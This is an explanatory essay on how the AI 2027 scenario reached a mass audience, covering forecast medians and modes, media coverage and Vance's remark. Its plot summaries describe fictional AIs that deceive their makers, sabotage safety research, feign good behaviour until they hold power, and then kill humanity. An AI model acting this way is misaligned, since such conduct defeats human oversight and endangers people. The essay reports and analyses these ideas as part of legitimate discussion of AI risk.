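# How the AI 2027 scenario reached a mass audience

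## What AI 2027 said and how its dates were meant

AI 2027 is a month-by-month story about the arrival of artificial intelligence far more capable than people. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that makes forecasts about AI, published it on a dedicated website on 3 April 2025. The story opens in the middle of 2025 and splits late in 2027 into two endings. In the race ending, AI kills humanity, and in the slowdown ending, humans keep control of it. Over the next year and a half, the scenario reached a mass audience through a newspaper profile, podcasts, a remark by the US Vice President and YouTube films with millions of views. Much of that audience learned about it from other people's retellings rather than the original.

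### The authors and the plot

Five people signed the scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who had written an earlier AI scenario in 2021. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster. Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation, and Romeo Dean was a Harvard student who specialised in forecasting the production and use of AI chips. These four wrote the content, and the fifth, the blogger Scott Alexander, rewrote it. He introduced the team to his readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, where he described himself as a part-time volunteer since the previous October. On the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the team thanks him for the rewriting and credits him with "the fun parts of the text".

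They wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking after each what would happen next. They repeatedly finished a draft, scrapped it, and started over. They also drew on comments from more than a hundred people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are role-playing games that simulate the development of advanced AI.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that bets on using AI to speed up AI research. By late 2025 it has Agent-1, a model that is especially good at helping AI researchers. Agent-2 follows in January 2027, and China steals it in February. In March OpenBrain has Agent-3, which programs better than any human. In July the company announces that it has achieved AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches humans at nearly all intellectual work) and sells a cheaper version to the public. By September Agent-4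 does AI research better than any person. It is also misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones its makers tried to give it, and OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that it is sabotaging their work. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent, China's leading AI company, is two months behind. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve it, Agent-5 wins the US government's trust, and in 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a sham peace under which a joint successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases biological weapons in major cities, and drones hunt down the survivors. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to stop using Agent-4, shuts it down and rebuilds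 from a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. Superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, then arrives in April 2028 and answers to the committee. A treaty with China follows in July, and by about 2030 a world government under American control oversees the settlement of the solar system.

In the race ending, the superhuman coder (an AI that does the work of the best human programmer, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies) arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence in December 2027. AI 2027 calls that December probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. AI overtakes people in 2027, but humanity dies about two and a half years later, on a date given only as "mid-2030", so a retelling in which humanity dies in 2027 has the wrong year. In the slowdown ending, superintelligence arrives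 after 2027.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them at each step. They added the other ending afterwards to show a more hopeful way things could go from roughly the same starting point, and they warned that they would not recommend many of the choices people make in that ending.

### The most likely year and the fifty-fifty date

A forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability, which people in the field call a timeline, spreads probability over many years. It can be summarized as a single date in more than one way. The modal year is the one the forecaster thinks most likely, while the median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of happening. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, defines both terms.

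The two can sit years apart. Here is a made-up forecast for AGI, as someone might have held it in the spring of 2025:

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3% | 3% |
| 2026 | 10% | 13% |
| 2027 | 18% | 31% |
| 2028 | 14% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| 2030 | 8% | 63% |
| Later, or never | 37%, with no single year above 6% | |

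The most likely year is 2027, because no other year gets as much as 18%. But the running total doesn't pass 50% until about halfway through 2029, which is the median. Someone with this forecast could truthfully call 2027 the most likely year for AGI while also giving a 69% chance that it won't arrive by the end of that year.

If ten percentage points are then moved out of 2028, 2029 and 2030 (four, three and three) and spread thinly over the years after 2030, the median moves into 2030 but the modal year stays the same. A person can therefore become more doubtful about AI without changing their answer about which year is most likely. If a journalist compares last year's mode with this year's median, the gap will look like a change of mind even when there has been none.

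The median falls later than the mode mostly because a project like this can be delayed in many ways. Suppose a forecaster is sure that AGI will come in 2027 if nothing interrupts the work. She lists seven possible interruptions, including a war over Taiwan that cuts off the supply of chips, a market crash that reduces funding for datacentres, a restrictive law, and a research method that stops producing results. She gives each a 10% chance and treats them as independent. The chance that none of them happens is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48%. Although each delay is unlikely, she should think it slightly more likely than not that at least one will occur, which pushes her median past 2027.

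Her modal year doesn't move. The interruptions differ in length, so they scatter the remaining 52% over many later years, and no single one of those years collects anything close to 48%. Good luck can't restore the balance either. In April 2025 the end of 2027 was less than three years off, so a lucky breakthrough could save two years or so, whereas a war could cost ten. (Treating the delays as independent is a simplification. A war over Taiwan would probably bring on a market crash as well, and where delays tend to come together the chance of escaping all of them is somewhat higher than 48%.)

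### What the authors believed in April 2025

At publication the authors' modal year for AGI was 2027. Their medians were later, and they differed: 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland.

The team published two variants of a statistical model alongside the scenario, which gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the arrival of the superhuman coder. Lifland, one of the scenario's principal authors, put his own median at 2030, meaning he gave even odds that the milestone would arrive by then, about three years later than in the story. He explains in the AI Futures Project post that he gave some weight to the possibility that the model was wrong or incomplete, and some to other ways of estimating, which on the whole gave later dates. He then added a year to get from the superhuman coder to AGI. Forecasters call the result of such adjustments an all-things-considered forecast.

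Kokotajlo's case is different because, according to the same post, his median for AGI was 2027 from the end of 2022 until January 2025. The team began the first draft during that period, in January 2024. He moved his median to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, chiefly because Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, had persuaded him that there is a sizeable gap between success on AI benchmarks and success at real work. Lifland gave a matching account on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), saying that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. So 2027 seems to have entered the project as the lead author's median, though by publication only the label "most likely year" still fitted.

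Even if AGI did arrive in 2027, most of the scenario's plot could still turn out wrong. Lifland told AXRP that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that detailed ones are useful to think through even when each is improbable. Twenty independent details, each with an 80% chance of coming true, have about a 1% chance of all coming true. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge in places that their details are uncertain. When the Department of Defense hires OpenBrain in late 2026, for example, they name the exact type of contract, then explain in a note that they are not at all confident in it and picked something specific for the sake of concreteness.

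### Where the doubts stood on the page

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* expresses a lot of uncertainty, some of it in the introduction that website visitors see before the story begins. The introduction calls the scenario a "best guess" and "one of many possible futures", and compares its "impossible task" to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. The foreword to the PDF edition says that "much of this is guesswork". It also says it is "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade, which is probably the closest statement of the central claim and is a good deal weaker than a prediction for 2027.

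A reader could not have learned from these phrases that the authors gave AGI less than even odds of arriving by the end of 2027. For that, the reader had to go to the first footnote, which is attached to the words about the best guess. In the note, as it stood in November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors write that they disagree somewhat among themselves, that their median date for AGI is "somewhat longer" than the scenario's, and that the scenario depicts "something like our mode". They give no years, neither 2028 nor 2031, and a reader who didn't know the difference between a mode and a median would have learned little from the note.

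More caveats were in boxes that readers had to open, which became appendices in the PDF. In one, placed at the end of 2026 in the story, the authors explain that everything up to that point rests largely on extending existing trends, and that what follows is much less predictable because AI has begun to speed up its own development. They also describe the course of 2027 as "roughly our median guess". They mean the speed at which AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outdoing all humans at everything, and they add that this could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster. But someone skimming the box would have seen "median" right beside 2027, when by then 2027 was nobody's median for AGI. In another box, placed at the October 2027 decision, they compare guessing the strategy of AIs more capable than people to predicting the moves of a far better chess player.

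The AI Futures Project gave one of the plainest warnings on a separate page, *About Us*. It explains there that the tabletop exercise starts in April 2027 of the scenario because that is the last period that feels to the team "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The leak, the committee vote, both endings and the extinction all come later.

On 22 November 2025 the authors added a bracketed paragraph to the introduction, stating that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat longer. Two months later, in the post that defines the terms, the AI Futures Project team conceded that they had not reported their old medians very prominently. That seems fair, because the distinction that mattered most for the title was in a footnote, without numbers, for more than seven months in which a great many people heard about the scenario. Even so, a careful reader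 of the introduction would not have thought the authors were certain.

### Visits, views, watch hours and readers

How many people AI 2027 reached depends on what one counts. A visit is one opening of a web page, so someone who comes back three times can add three visits, and someone who closes the page after ten seconds counts as much as someone who stays for the whole story. A view is one start of a video. Watch hours are the total hours of video played across all viewers.

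Watch hours give some information about attention that views don't. If a half-hour film has a million views and everyone watched all of it, it would have 500,000 watch hours. If it has only 200,000, the average view lasted twelve minutes, and many people presumably left before the end. Neither number counts different people, since one person can start a film twice and a whole classroom can watch it once. Both also measure the film's audience rather than the original's readers. Someone who watches all of a YouTube version of AI 2027 has seen the film-maker's account of it and may never have read any of the original, including the footnote about the mode.

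None of these measures shows how many people read the scenario. It is long, with two endings and twenty-three appendices in the PDF, so the share of visitors who finished it could be small. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a later scenario by the same team in 2026, describe AI 2027 as "read by millions". That may be true if reading a few paragraphs counts, but millions of visits would not be enough to show it.

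## The launch website, the New York Times profile and the first podcasts

Scott Alexander first read AI 2027 as a "giant, giant spreadsheet", before it was written as a story, he told Dwarkesh Patel in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, a podcast episode released on launch day. Alexander had been thinking about AI for more than ten years, but he said that following a specific sequence of events made the dangers much more concrete to him, especially an arms race with China. He became convinced that more people needed to see the scenario.

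By then the others had been at work for months. Lifland explained in *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), an episode of the Lawfare podcast, that the team asked for help on the subjects it knew least about. For example, it wasn't sure how US-China relations should go in the slowdown ending, so it sent a document to people with relevant expertise. In the tabletop exercises, people who had worked in government played the US government, and technical experts often played the AIs.

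Alexander told Patel that the team had two aims. The first was simply to have a concrete scenario, because people heard the heads of AI companies promise AGI in three years and couldn't see how today's chatbots would get there. The second, which he called the hard part, was to be right. Lifland told Lawfare's listeners that the scenario was also a communication tool, and he hoped that people would grasp the importance of the subject "on a gut level".

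### A website with a moving panel

The AI Futures Project made the website with Lightcone Infrastructure, a Berkeley nonprofit that runs an online forum and a conference venue. A panel of figures sits beside the text and changes as the reader moves through the months. Kokotajlo told Patel that the project published the scenario on a website partly because of this panel.

One of the figures is the progress multiplier, which compares the speed of AI research with and without AI's help. At a multiplier of five, a month of research achieves what would take five months without AI. Readers can watch the number rise as they follow the plot, which gives them some sense of the acceleration even if they don't read the research behind it.

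The site's design drew attention, and its panel evidently spread without the story. UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Radically unpredictable times* (2025), a short post of 16 May, called the design "amazing" and linked to the site alongside two New York Times articles that took opposite views of how soon powerful AI would arrive. Somebody else put a dancing anime girl in front of the panel, and a San Francisco bar played the result at an "AGI Readiness Happy Hour". Kokotajlo and colleagues reported this on their blog and joked that it was exactly what they had been going for.

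### Publication on 3 April

About a week before the release, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, visited Kokotajlo and Lifland at their small office in a Berkeley co-working space. On 3 April the website went live, Patel released his interview, and Alexander announced the scenario on his blog. The text also appeared on forums whose members already followed the debate about AI risk. Roose's article came out the same week.

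Alexander told readers of Astral Codex Ten that he doesn't usually do podcasts, but that he hoped his celebrity would get people to listen to Kokotajlo. He compared himself to a Hollywood actor who appears beside an aid expert to discuss a famine.

Alexander also wrote much more frankly about the date in his launch-day post than the team did on the website, where its longer timelines were left to a footnote without numbers. He subtitled the post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated" and answered "Sort of no" to the question of whether the team really thought things would move this fast. He reported that Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 and that other members, including himself, had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. They had kept the story in 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested thinking of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario",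 meaning that things would go more slowly in about four futures out of five.

The launch went well, though it didn't astonish its planners. Lifland had forecast its reception, and he told Lawfare that views on Twitter were at around the 70th or 75th percentile of what he expected.

### What Roose told readers of the Times

Roose opened his *Times* article with scenes set in 2027, in which Chinese spies have stolen America's AI secrets, the White House is rushing to retaliate, and engineers at a leading lab have caught their models deceiving them. He then explained that a nonprofit had imagined these scenes, and called the result "rigorously researched science fiction" that used the group's best guesses as plot points. The article also appeared outside the *Times*, for instance in Malaysia as The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025).

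He wrote that the authors expected AI to surpass human intelligence in the next two to three years. He quoted Kokotajlo as saying they predicted AI agents that would be "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". At the office whiteboard, Kokotajlo had taken him through a timetable. If current trends held, a superhuman coder would arrive in early 2027 and a superhuman AI researcher by the middle of the year. An AI that knows more than people do about building AI would follow in late 2027 or early 2028, with superintelligence soon after.

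The words "the authors" and "we" merged Kokotajlo's and Lifland's different forecasts. Two to three years from April 2025 ends in April 2028. Kokotajlo, whose median was 2028, could reasonably say "by the end of 2027 or so", but Lifland's median was 2031. Roose mentioned neither median, nor that 2027 was only the most likely year. Kokotajlo is partly responsible, since the sentence that merged their views was his own. The Star also printed it under the photograph of the two men, where someone who skipped the article would still have seen it.

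Roose's summary of the plot follows OpenBrain from Agent-1 to Agent-4. It stops in "late 2027, when the scenario ends", with Agent-4 making a year's worth of research breakthroughs every week and threatening to go rogue. The scenario actually splits into two endings at roughly that point, and Roose described neither. Because it left out the extinction, the article was in this respect much less alarming than the original.

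He did ask Kokotajlo what life might be like in 2030, and Kokotajlo admitted he wasn't sure. If the next few years went well, he said, most people might live much as they do now, with robot factories in nearby special economic zones making everything they needed. If they went badly, perhaps the sky would be full of pollution and the people would be dead. "Something like that", he added. The article therefore includes both a good and a bad future, but only as guesses Kokotajlo made when pressed.

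The one outside critic was Ali Farhadi, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, a research lab in Seattle. He had reviewed the scenario and said that it didn't seem to be "grounded in scientific evidence". Roose supplied more doubts himself:

- He wasn't convinced that AI systems which were superhuman at coding would automatically pick up the other skills that general intelligence needs.
- He distrusted forecasts in which progress is smooth and exponential and meets no major bottlenecks.
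- He pointed out that current AI tools could "barely order a burrito on DoorDash without getting stuck".
- He worried that a dramatic story leaves out boring outcomes, such as one in which AI is generally well behaved.

He also told readers that Kokotajlo had put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%, and that both men had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that has been warning about AI for years. In the forecast's favor, he noted that several of Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions had proved accurate and that some of the largest technology companies were planning for a world after AGI. He concluded that this kind of forecasting was worth doing.

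The *Times* article is fair-minded and includes plenty of doubt, but nearly all of it comes from Roose or Farhadi. The authors come across as "confident" that the gaps in AI's abilities will shrink quickly. They themselves leaned towards later dates, as readers of Alexander's blog that week would have known, but someone who read only the *Times* would have thought that outsiders were disputing a forecast for 2027 that the authors firmly held.

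### Which caveats survived three hours with Patel

Roose covered the objection about bottlenecks in one sentence, while Patel returned to it repeatedly in an interview. Metacast's *2027 Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a podcast app's page for the episode, lists its length as three hours and four minutes.

With that much time, Kokotajlo could explain how the forecast gets from better coding to superintelligence within about a year. The team divided the process into milestones. For each one it estimated how long the work would take and how much the AI available by then would speed it up. Kokotajlo guessed that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve about five times as fast as now, and a superhuman AI researcher about 25 times as fast. After that the figure might reach the hundreds or even a thousand. If some improvement in algorithms would take human researchers ten years, a speed-up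 of 25 brings it down to about five months. (Overall progress speeds up by less, because computing power keeps growing at its usual rate. Kokotajlo thought that a fivefold gain in algorithms would mean about 2.5 times the progress in total.)

Alexander also said the team's timelines were really like 2070 or 2100, except that the last fifty to seventy years all happen during 2027 and 2028. The *Times* article gives the milestones but almost none of this arithmetic, without which the "short hop" seems to rest on faith.

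Alexander gave the first caveat within minutes, saying that the usual result of a forecast like this is "being totally humiliated when everything goes completely differently". Many of the later caveats were about how long a particular step would take. Patel doubted that a huge population of AI researchers could learn to run itself as an organisation in the scenario's six to eight months. Kokotajlo replied that it might take eighteen months, or perhaps only two. He then asked Patel when a robot economy could keep going without people if superintelligence existed in early 2028. Patel guessed 2040. Kokotajlo took this to mean ten years instead of the scenario's one, and said they agreed on the core model.

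So the listener heard plenty of uncertainty about speed, but the uncertainty about the starting date was much harder to pick out. Early on, Kokotajlo described the scenario as "trying to be sort of like our median guess". He meant the pace of progress, as did a similar phrase on the website, but a listener could easily have thought he meant the year. Later Patel asked why they didn't begin with a 0.01% chance of such a wild event and demand extremely strong evidence "before making that your modal view". "Modal" was the right word for 2027, but nobody explained it, and Alexander answered a different part of the question.

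Alexander gave his clearest statement of his own view about an hour and twenty minutes in, during an argument about Dyson spheres, which are hypothetical structures built around a star to collect its energy. He remarked in passing that he saw "only like 20% chance" of things going as fast as the scenario, and was defending that possibility against an imagined sceptic who would rule it out. He said that pace was Kokotajlo's estimate, not his own median, though Kokotajlo's median was by then no longer 2027 either. The figure matches the 80th percentile in Alexander's blog post, but it is surprising to hear it from a co-author who had spent eighty minutes arguing for the forecast. Until then, neither man had given the year by which he thought AGI more likely than not.

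Patel then asked about the two endings, and Kokotajlo described both. He stressed that the evidence of misalignment at the point where the endings split is inconclusive, because it comes from lie detectors that might be giving false alarms.

Listeners who stayed for an hour and a half heard about both endings and heard one author disown the date. But the episode was billed as a breakdown of every month "from now until the 2027 intelligence explosion", which made the date sound settled, and far more people must have seen that description than heard the remark about 20%.

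### Talk radio, security lawyers and poker players

The other April programmes reached different audiences. Kokotajlo appeared on Hard Fork, the *New York Times* technology podcast, and on Win Win, hosted by the former poker champion Liv Boeree. He also went on the programme of Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster whose listeners would not normally come across blogs about forecasting. Lifland gave an interview to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, and he and Kokotajlo appeared together on Lawfare, which covers national security and law. Members of the team spoke at Harvard, at OpenAI and at the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation. YouTube commentators also made their own summaries and reviews.

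The Lawfare conversation is far shorter than Patel's but has clearer caveats about the date. Kokotajlo began with the website's line about many possible futures and added that the real one would probably be quite different in many ways. The host, Kevin Frazier, then asked him directly about his degree of uncertainty, whereas Patel had mostly argued with the mechanism. Kokotajlo gave a range from the end of 2025 to 2031 for the arrival of the superhuman coder and put his "50% mark" at early 2028. He said that Lifland's mark was different, "but not that different". Lifland's median for that milestone was 2030, about two years later, so the remark understated their disagreement. Lifland told listeners that the transformation could come within three or five years, or perhaps ten or twenty.

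Frazier also read out Farhadi's criticism from the *Times*. Kokotajlo responded by asking whether anyone could point to anything "remotely as good", and offered prizes of a couple of thousand dollars for strong objections and rival scenarios. That doesn't answer Farhadi, because even the best forecast available can rest on weak evidence. Kokotajlo had given a better answer earlier in the episode, when he described new tests in which an AI system works alone on an engineering problem for up to eight hours. He said scores were rising so fast that AI might master these tests within a year or two, but that the first system to do so would probably still fall short of a superhuman coder, since the tasks were short and well defined.

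On Risky Business, the forecaster Nate Silver and the writer Maria Konnikova discussed the scenario without any of its authors. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the episode as mostly a summary and say the strongest criticism was about whether AI could manipulate people. Silver argued that good poker players learn to resist manipulation. Konnikova, who has also played professionally, replied that this is easy in poker, where you know your opponents are trying to trick you, but harder in life, where you have to stay open to real alliances. The authors enjoyed the argument but thought it beside the point. They had tried not to make the plot depend too heavily on manipulation, and their overall forecast would be the same if AI turned out to be bad at it.

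The bets people offered are some evidence of what they took from the scenario. The authors had invited sceptics to bet against them, and complained that most proposals came down to whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028. They did agree terms with Diego Basch, who staked $100 at even odds that no superhuman coder would exist by the end of 2028. Judged by their own median forecasts, that bet was slightly favourable for Kokotajlo, at early 2028, and unfavourable for Lifland, at 2030. Jan Kulveit made the more unusual bet of $800 to win $100 that AI 2027 would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's forecast from 2021, which makes sense only if he thought AI 2027 had less than a one-in-nine chance of doing as well.

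### From visitors to readers

A few weeks after the launch, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that "almost a million people" had visited the webpage and that 166,000 had watched their launch-day interview with Patel. By June 2026 the interview had 333,200 views on YouTube, so about half of the views in its first fourteen months came in the first few weeks.

The website's visitor figure changed as other people repeated it. Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Kokotajlo in September 2025 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice and is concerned about risks from AI. The episode notes include the claim "Over a million people read it in the first few weeks". This presumably goes back to the authors' own count, which was that almost a million people visited the website in the same period. A later, fuller count might justify the larger number, but not the change from "visited"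 to "read". The notes also give 2027 as Kokotajlo's median at publication, but that was his most likely year, and his median was 2028.

By the summer of 2026, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) were describing AI 2027 as "read by millions". Their description covered more than the first few weeks, and the site had drawn millions of visitors by then. In 2025 it had about five million unique users and ten million page views. A unique user is usually a browser or a device, so someone who opens the site on both a phone and a laptop can count twice. The average of two page views per user over the year suggests that most people came once.

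Similarweb (2025), which estimates website traffic, put the average visit to the AI 2027 website in October 2025 at two minutes and 45 seconds, enough to read about 690 words at 250 words a minute. A minority of visitors may have read much more. Similarweb also estimated that 49% of visits went no further than one page. If half of all visits lasted ten seconds, the other half would have to average five minutes and 20 seconds, which is still only enough for about 1,300 words of a long story.

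These estimates are rough. The 49% includes people who read one long page to the bottom and then closed it, as well as people who left at once. October's visitors may also have been more casual than April's, many of whom presumably came from Alexander's blog or from forums where people read long documents for pleasure. If one in ten of the first million visitors finished at least one ending, which is a generous assumption, that would make 100,000 readers. This is a remarkable number for a document of this kind, and a tenth of the number in the podcast notes.

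Even some of the people who interviewed the authors went through the scenario quickly. Ross Douthat, a *Times* columnist, told Kokotajlo in their May interview that he had read it "pretty quickly" when it came out. Frazier had arranged his interview at such short notice that he listened to part of the scenario at 1.25 times normal speed while out running. He apologised on air and promised to go back for the full experience.

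## Ross Douthat's interview and Vice President Vance's remark

Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo on an early episode of his new *New York Times* podcast, *Interesting Times*, released on 15 May 2025, six weeks after the scenario. The next guest was Vice President JD Vance. In his episode, released on 21 May, Vance said in passing that he had read Kokotajlo's paper. People have since cited this short sentence to show how far AI 2027 reached, and also to argue that its most powerful reader missed the point.

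### Kokotajlo corrects the date

The *Times* ran the transcript under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination", with a line below it suggesting that losing your job might be the best case. In his introduction to *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) said that by 2027 "some kind of machine god may be with us", which might bring a weird utopia without scarcity or threaten to kill everyone. He at least pointed to both of the scenario's endings, which Roose's article did not cover.

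Kokotajlo added what he called a disclaimer as soon as Douthat turned to the forecast. He said that the scenario was a best guess, that events could go faster or slower, and that his current guess was "more like 2028 instead of 2027". Douthat replied that an extra year of human civilization was very exciting.

This disclaimer was plainer than anything about the date in Roose's article, and it came early enough for most listeners to hear it. But it was slightly misleading, because the word "currently" made 2028 sound like a revision since publication, although it had been Kokotajlo's median since February. A listener could easily have concluded that the forecast had slipped by a year in six weeks. Kokotajlo was also speaking only for himself, and he didn't mention Lifland's later date. He then returned to the story's dates and the word "we", saying that the authors predicted AI would be able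 to automate the work of software engineers in early 2027.

Douthat mainly wanted to know whether the story could happen at all, "whether it happens in 2027 or 2037". His main doubt was about the physical world. Even if a superintelligence designed a perfect robot plumber, somebody would still have to find land for the factory, get permission to build on it and arrange the supplies. Douthat, who has written about American zoning disputes, would bet on five to ten years before many such factories existed. Kokotajlo thought this reasonable but expected it to go substantially faster, because governments would remove the obstacles. He asked Douthat to imagine a president whose AIs forecast that they could transform the economy in one year without the regulations or ten years with them, while China was pressing ahead.

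The episode covered the plot up to the fork and then both branches. Kokotajlo described the fork as a choice between a thorough cure for the AIs' deception and an easy fix that only hides it. After the easy fix, he said, the AIs behave well until they have enough power to stop pretending, and then "they kill all the people, all the humans". He saw risks in the other branch too. He said dictators today have some reason to treat their people decently, because they depend on them for wealth and soldiers. Once AIs and robots supply both, that reason disappears, and whoever commands the AIs could rule without anyone's consent. He thought democratic control was possible, on the model of the US army, but wouldn't happen by default.

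Listeners therefore heard most of the scenario's argument and a correction to its date. The next day, Douthat promoted the episode in a newsletter, *Will A.I. dominate everything by 2027?* (2025), which described a forecast of an intelligence explosion "in the next two years" and left out the corrected date of 2028. He included Kokotajlo's concession that reality would probably be different, and told readers that he wasn't moving his family to a bunker in Alaska.

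His reasons for taking the forecast seriously mostly didn't depend on the date. Aggressive predictions about AI, including Kokotajlo's from 2021, had tended to be more accurate than cautious ones. Slower progress would still bring milder forms of the same troubles, such as people feeling obsolete or an AI system causing a great disaster. And many of the people running the AI companies had equally radical visions, which mattered even if they were deluded.

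### What Vance said in Rome

Vance was in Rome for the inaugural Mass of Pope Leo XIV. He told Douthat that he had met the Pope that day, and Catholic World Report's *In new interview, JD Vance explains how his Catholic faith informs his political views* (2025) dates the papal meeting to 19 May. Douthat therefore interviewed him four days after the Kokotajlo episode came out. The interview, recorded at the American embassy, lasts an hour and six minutes and is mostly about faith, immigration and trade. AI takes up less than ten minutes, towards the end.

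In *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, Douthat (2025) introduced AI through the Pope's choice of name, which honoured Leo XIII, who shaped the Catholic response to the industrial age. Noting that Vance had been a point person for the administration on AI, Douthat asked how likely it was that AI would transform the economy while Vance was in office. He also asked how much Vance worried about the technology's downsides, since "the last guest on this podcast" had been prophesying doom. But he set extinction aside and asked for worries "not even on the apocalyptic scale", about culture and people's sense of their own obsolescence.

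Vance was relaxed about AI's effect on jobs. He said that people in the 1970s had predicted cash machines would put bank tellers out of work, but that there are more tellers today than before, doing somewhat different and more productive work. Douthat pointed out that this implied slower change than others were predicting, and Vance agreed that he expected a relatively slow pace. He thought truck drivers might end up with better hours and higher wages.

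Vance was much more worried about loneliness. He said young men and women were already dating less, and he partly blamed technology. He feared that millions of teenagers might get used to chatbots designed to keep them hooked, and then find other people disappointing because people have wants and needs of their own. He had talked to the Pope about this that day. He also said that the world might soon have no effective cybersecurity, which would leave bank accounts unsafe, and that AI might disrupt communications through strange events in space.

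"I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," Vance said. He added that he hadn't listened to the podcast. He had just said "but" when Douthat interrupted with "If you read the paper, you got the gist" and announced a last question on the subject.

Vance said nothing else about AI 2027 in the interview. He didn't name it, but there is little doubt which paper he meant, since Douthat's previous guest was Kokotajlo. He didn't say when he had read it, whether he had finished it, or what he thought of its dates or endings, though he may have been about to when Douthat interrupted.

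Judging by his other answers, the scenario evidently hadn't persuaded Vance about jobs. The story of the bank tellers depends on displaced workers finding something else to do. Kokotajlo had told Douthat that AGI differs from earlier machines because it could do the new jobs too. Vance may have known this argument and rejected it, or skimmed past it. He expected a relatively slow pace of change, so he didn't believe that AI would overtake people at everything by the end of 2027.

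Vance's security worries are harder to trace to AI 2027. He mentioned the paper straight after saying that he was worried about "this stuff", so the two may well be connected. But criminals or hostile governments can use AI that has no hidden goals of its own to break into banks or knock out satellites. A vice president hears about such threats from many people, and AI 2027 could have been one source among dozens.

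Douthat's remark about the gist was true of the plot, but readers of the paper missed Kokotajlo's own guess of 2028, which he gave on the podcast and the website did not include. Unless Vance had followed the matter elsewhere, he would have known less about what Kokotajlo believed than someone who had heard the first part of the episode.

### The question about a pause

Douthat's last question on AI was whether the US government would be able to pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he didn't mean "the ultimate Skynet scenario", a reference to the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. He then mentioned "the arms race component", which he said Vance had already described.

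Vance said twice that he didn't know. If America paused, he asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" If China kept going, he said, Americans might find themselves enslaved to AI under Chinese influence. Returning to the Pope, he said the American government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership" through the changes AI would bring, at least not on the full scale, but the Church had been built for this. He hoped Leo would provide that leadership.

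The critic SE Gyges took this exchange as evidence that people had broadly received AI 2027 as a cautionary tale about competition with China, and much less as one about building AI unsafely. Vance was the prime example. If AI 2027 was meant to make the White House's point man on AI take a pause seriously, Gyges argued, it had failed completely. Gyges blamed how the story is told. The arms race drives the plot and supplies most of the suspense, and only the American AI ever turns out to be safe, so a reader could come away thinking that safety and an American victory are the same thing.

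This view has some merit. Vance feared that China would keep going and come out ahead, which assumes that China could control what it built. In AI 2027, it can't. America presses on for fear of China in one ending, which dooms both countries, but in the other it is saved by stopping while China still races. The scenario is partly a story about people who reason as Vance did and are wrong. Vance didn't ask how the harm from a pause would compare with losing control altogether, as someone who had absorbed that lesson might have.

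It would be unfair to expect all this from an unprepared reply of a few sentences, though. Douthat brought up the arms race. He credited it to Vance, but in the published version Vance hadn't used the phrase in his earlier answers about AI. Douthat had also told Kokotajlo that the race with China was "actually crucial" to how the scenario plays out. So the China part of the exchange may come more from Douthat's memory of AI 2027 than from Vance's.

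Vance already thought in these terms before AI 2027 came out. In PBS's *Pope Leo warns AI should be disarmed in manifesto on potential dangers*, a discussion from 2026, the guest Christopher Hale recalled that Vance had gone to Europe in February 2025, two months before the scenario's release, and called for less talk about guardrails and more about innovation. What Vance said in May fits what he had said in February, so it isn't evidence that the scenario made him more inclined to race.

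Defenders of the scenario read the same words as a success. One of them replied to Gyges that policymakers in Washington had seen every new technology as a contest with China for a decade or more, so it was remarkable that Vance hadn't dismissed a pause outright. Zvi had made much the same point the week of the interview in *AI #117*, an issue of his weekly AI newsletter. He wrote that the argument about bank tellers keeps coming back however often people refute it. But he thought Vance was taking the larger dangers seriously, and he was happy to treat the answer as an "opening bid" from someone who might pause if China did too. Gyges still disagreed, replying that policymakers who are offered a choice between pausing and beating China will always choose to beat China.

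Both sides read too much into Vance's "I don't know". He asked what would happen if China didn't agree to pause, but he didn't say he would pause if it did. He also didn't rule out a pause, though he could easily have done so. His answer shows at most that he knew the question and had no solution to it.

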